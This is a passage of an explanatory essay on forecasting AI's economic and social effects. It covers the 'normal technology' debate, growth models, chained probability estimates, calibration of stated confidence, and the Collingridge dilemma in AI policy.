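Brooks's complaint about "magic" has held up better. He argued that if people imagine a future AI without any limits, nobody can refute what they say about it. A forecast that AI will raise growth to 10% by 2040 could turn out to be wrong, but no evidence could disprove a forecast that it will do things beyond human understanding.

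A better argument for expecting little change is that most things change slowly, which is why the rule of predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament. This argument relies on a base rate, so its strength depends on which past cases one counts.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, class AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

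They argue mainly that AI's social effects will be delayed. On the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan described four steps. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn that into products, and users learn how to fit the products into their work. Then businesses, laws and customs adapt, which he considers the slowest step. If he is right, electricity's forty-year lag is a better guide to the pace of AI's effects than any test score, and people will have time to correct mistakes.

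Critics accept much of this but deny that it makes AI normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually". Agriculture supports that objection, because it took thousands of years to spread and still changed nearly everything about how people lived. A version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, adds that AI resembles smartphones and social media more than personal computers, and that those spread within years, not decades. The point about agriculture is sound, but it does not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, because people who face a slow transformation have time to adapt even if it is unlike any earlier one.

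The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, but better. If it does, theahura considers it almost true by definition that no jobs will be left. That goes too far, because laws may require a human judge and some customers may pay for a human nurse. But the economists' forecast is also odd, because they imagined machines that surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and still expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *Will A.I. take your job?* that economists rely too heavily on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began and too little on the rest of history.

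The choice of reference class can change the answer a great deal. A simple formula called the rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time if it has happened k times in n cases:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Six very broad inventions (the steam engine, the railway, electricity, the car, the computer and the internet) all failed to make the economy grow ten times as fast. Given no successes in six cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for a seventh at 1/8, or about 12%. Counting a hundred notable inventions instead gives 1/102, or about 1%. The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally plausible to begin with, so neither number deserves much trust. But six cases are clearly too few to justify near certainty about the next one.

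Neither class includes a machine that could do research by itself, and there is a specific reason to think such a machine might break the pattern. New ideas have always come from people, and a richer economy does not quickly produce more researchers. If AI could do research, extra income could buy more computers, these would make more discoveries, and the discoveries would raise income again. Suppose that growth speeds up in proportion to output. Starting from output Y₀ and a growth rate g, output after t years is

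$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - g\,t}$$

If g is 2%, output doubles in 25 years, compared with 35 years at a steady 2%. By then growth has reached 4%, and the next doubling takes only 12.5 years. After 50 years the formula gives infinite output, which no real economy can reach. Something must therefore slow the process down, and the dispute is about how soon that happens.

The economist Luis Garicano expects bottlenecks to slow AI-driven growth early. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AI will probably matter as much as the Industrial Revolution but will not bring the growth that many in Silicon Valley predict. His example is a cancer drug, which needs years of clinical trials however quickly AI invents it. If a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.7 times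 as fast.

Economic models of AI can produce either ordinary or explosive growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. After ten years at 18%, an economy would be more than five times its original size. Asterisk describes a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others.

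Debate has not resolved the disagreement either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster first gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case in a way that side would accept, and their forecasts still did not converge. Asterisk attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which make it sensible for people to keep the beliefs they started with.

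Someone without strong starting beliefs has no good reason to be as confident as either group. AI already proves theorems, so people will soon be able to see whether faster discovery in mathematics and software speeds up work that needs trials, factories or permits. If it does, ordinary inventions will become a much worse guide to AI's effects.

### Rapid progress without upheaval

Some people in the AI industry now criticise their own forecasting record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that "we" had forecast the technology about right but had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Wolfe, 2026, *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*). The economist David Autor suggested two reasons why AI executives have become more cheerful about jobs. They may have noticed that the labour market is changing more slowly than they expected, or they may have realised that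 it is bad for business to say that their product will wreck the economy. Because the second reason may apply to Altman, his remark is weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong than it first appears.

The writer Richard Hanania made a similar argument in November 2026, in response to the common claim that AI insiders deserve trust because they have been right about so much. He says they predicted both that AI would improve very fast and that it would transform the world, and that only the first prediction has come true. He finds the lack of upheaval puzzling because AI has improved so much.

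Hanania is right that getting one step of a forecast right is no reason to trust the next step more. Suppose someone gives capable AI a 50% chance of arriving and a 30% chance of causing upheaval if it arrives. The chance of upheaval from AI is then 15%. When capable AI arrives, that chance should rise to 30%, but the arrival alone gives no reason to go higher.

Many forecasts of upheaval have not yet reached their deadlines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, or by 2030. The absence of mass unemployment so far is strong evidence against forecasts that it would arrive by 2026, but only weak evidence against forecasts that it will arrive in the 2030s.

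The pseudonymous critic Mouthy Infidel answered Hanania by pointing to measures of AI capability that have grown exponentially, including METR's. Extending those trends suggests that much more powerful systems will arrive soon. Hanania responded in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* with Naam's charts, which compare such projections with real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, also greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete at these companies.

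If Naam is right, AI is less capable at real work than the tests suggest. The capability forecasts would then have been less successful than Hanania says, and the lack of upheaval that puzzles him would be easier to explain.

Theahura's view suggests a different explanation. A job can survive as long as AI cannot do one essential part of it, as radiologists' jobs have. Employment could then stay almost steady through years of rapid progress and fall quickly once AI could do the remaining parts. If so, steady employment today would be poor evidence of whether employment will hold or fall over the next ten years.

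### Multiplying the steps

Dividing a forecast into steps makes it possible to see which one matters most. Take the claim that by 2040 AI will have left at least five million Americans without work. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI can do most office work as cheaply and as well as people by 2035. If it can, there is a 70% chance that most large firms use it for that work. If they do, there is a 60% chance that they need far fewer office workers. And if so, there is a 30% chance that five million or more of those workers fail to find other jobs. These numbers are only for illustration. Multiplying them gives

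$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.10$$

Raising the capability estimate from 80% to 95% raises the answer only from 10% to 12%. The last estimate is much less certain, because it depends on what new jobs appear. Varying it from 10% to 60% moves the answer from 3% to 20%. This forecaster would learn more from studying what happens to displaced workers than from AI benchmarks.

A serious fault of the method is that people tend to estimate each step as if it stood alone. They should estimate each probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, which is hard when one hidden cause affects every step. Here that cause might be how general the abilities of AI turn out to be. The table splits each estimate between two equally likely cases, and their average matches the single estimate in every row but the last.

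| Step | Single estimate | If AI can do nearly everything | If people remain essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Most large firms use it | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| They need far fewer workers | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Five million find no other job | 30% | 55% | 5% |
| All four | 10% | 42% | 0.5% |

The true chance is the average of 42% and 0.5%, or about 21%, twice the figure from the single estimates. Silver made an error of this kind in August 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. One surprise does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the popularity that carried Trump through the early stages also helped him in the later ones. Anyone who wants a small number can also get one by dividing the forecast into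 more steps.

The chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. New companies built around AI might take customers from older firms, which would then lay off office workers without having used AI. If that route had an independent 10% chance of putting five million people out of work, the total probability would rise from 21% to about 29% (1 − 0.79 × 0.90).

Both faults make the product too low. But people may also set the probability of each step too high, especially when a vivid story connects the steps, so the product is best used to find the weak step, not as a final probability.

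### What to do with a stated 90%

When a forecaster claims to be 90% sure, the obvious correction is to look at how often such claims have come true. About half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered roughly 90% likely did. If a new forecaster is just like them, a stated 90% should count as about 50%. If there is only a probability w that the old record applies, and the claim is otherwise well calibrated, the corrected figure is

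$$p = 0.5\,w + 0.9\,(1 - w)$$

With w at one half, a stated 90% becomes 70%.

The correction depends on having enough past claims. If 50 out of 100 came true, the forecaster's long-run success rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If 5 out of 10 came true, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Few people have made even ten comparable forecasts about how a technology would change society.

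Replacing a forecaster's stated confidence with the success rate of past forecasts can give far too high an answer for rare events. Suppose that one in five of the innovations people were seriously discussing in 1967 came about, compared with half of those Kahn and Wiener endorsed. Their endorsement then raised the odds fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Suppose an equally reliable forecaster is 90% sure of something that happens in only one case in a hundred. Multiplying odds of 1:99 by four gives 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. Replacing 90% with 50% would therefore overstate the chance more than tenfold.

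How much to discount a forecast also depends on its subject. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, so cutting a stated 90% to 50% would be too harsh for a forecast that extends a well-measured trend in computing. A bad record should also reduce confidence in forecasts that something will not happen, such as a 90% chance that AI will not cause mass unemployment. Past accuracy cannot be used to adjust forecasts of human extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct one.

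### Acting before anyone knows

Governments and companies must make decisions about AI before anyone can settle these questions. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, is the best-known account of this difficulty. Collingridge argued that people can easily control a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

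In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission on cars in the 1900s worried most about the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Dust was a real problem and people solved it, but nobody then could have justified restrictions on cars by predicting traffic jams and suburbs. By the time those appeared, millions of people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

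Narayanan and Kapoor stress how little anyone knows early in a technology's development. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they think new laws to prevent catastrophes from very advanced AI would be premature because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. They compare such laws with planning for an industrial society at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That history partly supports them. Britain did not have effective factory inspection until 1833, about sixty years after the first large cotton mills opened, so it was possible to regulate factories late. But by then a generation of children had grown up working in the mills, and lawmakers will have much less time to catch up if AI changes society in ten years instead of sixty.

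Collingridge advised choosing measures that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The precautions that followed the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA fit this advice because officials could relax them as evidence came in.

Two policies in the economists' survey differ in how easily a government could reverse them. One, supported by 72% of economists, would give workers displaced by automation up to $25,000 a year for at most two years of retraining. The other, supported by 37%, would pay every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax. A government could close the retraining scheme with little disruption but would find the monthly payment very hard to withdraw. Still, several of the economists doubted that programmes like retraining could keep up with rapid AI progress, so a measure that is easy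 to reverse may also be too weak.

Nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus the way a company can withdraw a faulty product. When the potential harm is permanent, restricting a technology early is often easier to correct than waiting, because governments can lift the restriction later.

Monitoring can make a delay less dangerous if people agree in advance on what would end it. For example, since 1970 American law has extended unemployment benefits in any state where unemployment passes a set level, without a new vote in Congress.

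Based on the economists' survey, a government could watch the share of adults in the workforce. The median economist expects it to be about 59% by 2030 if AI progress is rapid and 61.5% if it is slow, so a government might expand retraining if the share fell below 60%. But the difference between the two forecasts is small, and the pandemic pushed the monthly figure down to 60.1% in April 2020. A yearly average would prevent false alarms from such brief drops, since the 2020 average was close to 62%, but the government would then react months later.

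The share of working hours in which people use AI would give an earlier and clearer signal. The median economist expects this share to be 24% by 2030 if progress is rapid and 8% if it is slow. The share would not show whether workers were gaining or losing, so it could justify a closer look at employment but not a new benefit.

AI companies can report on capability earlier still. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved and proposed that developers use this measure to decide how fast to proceed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A sudden improvement would be a sign of more capable systems before anyone put them to work, but it would not show how many firms would use them or what would happen to those firms' workers.

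Any such trigger needs to specify an action as well as a number. If a government promises only to "review the situation" when workforce participation falls below 60%, officials will still have to argue about what to do when that happens, and by then the technology may be much harder to control.
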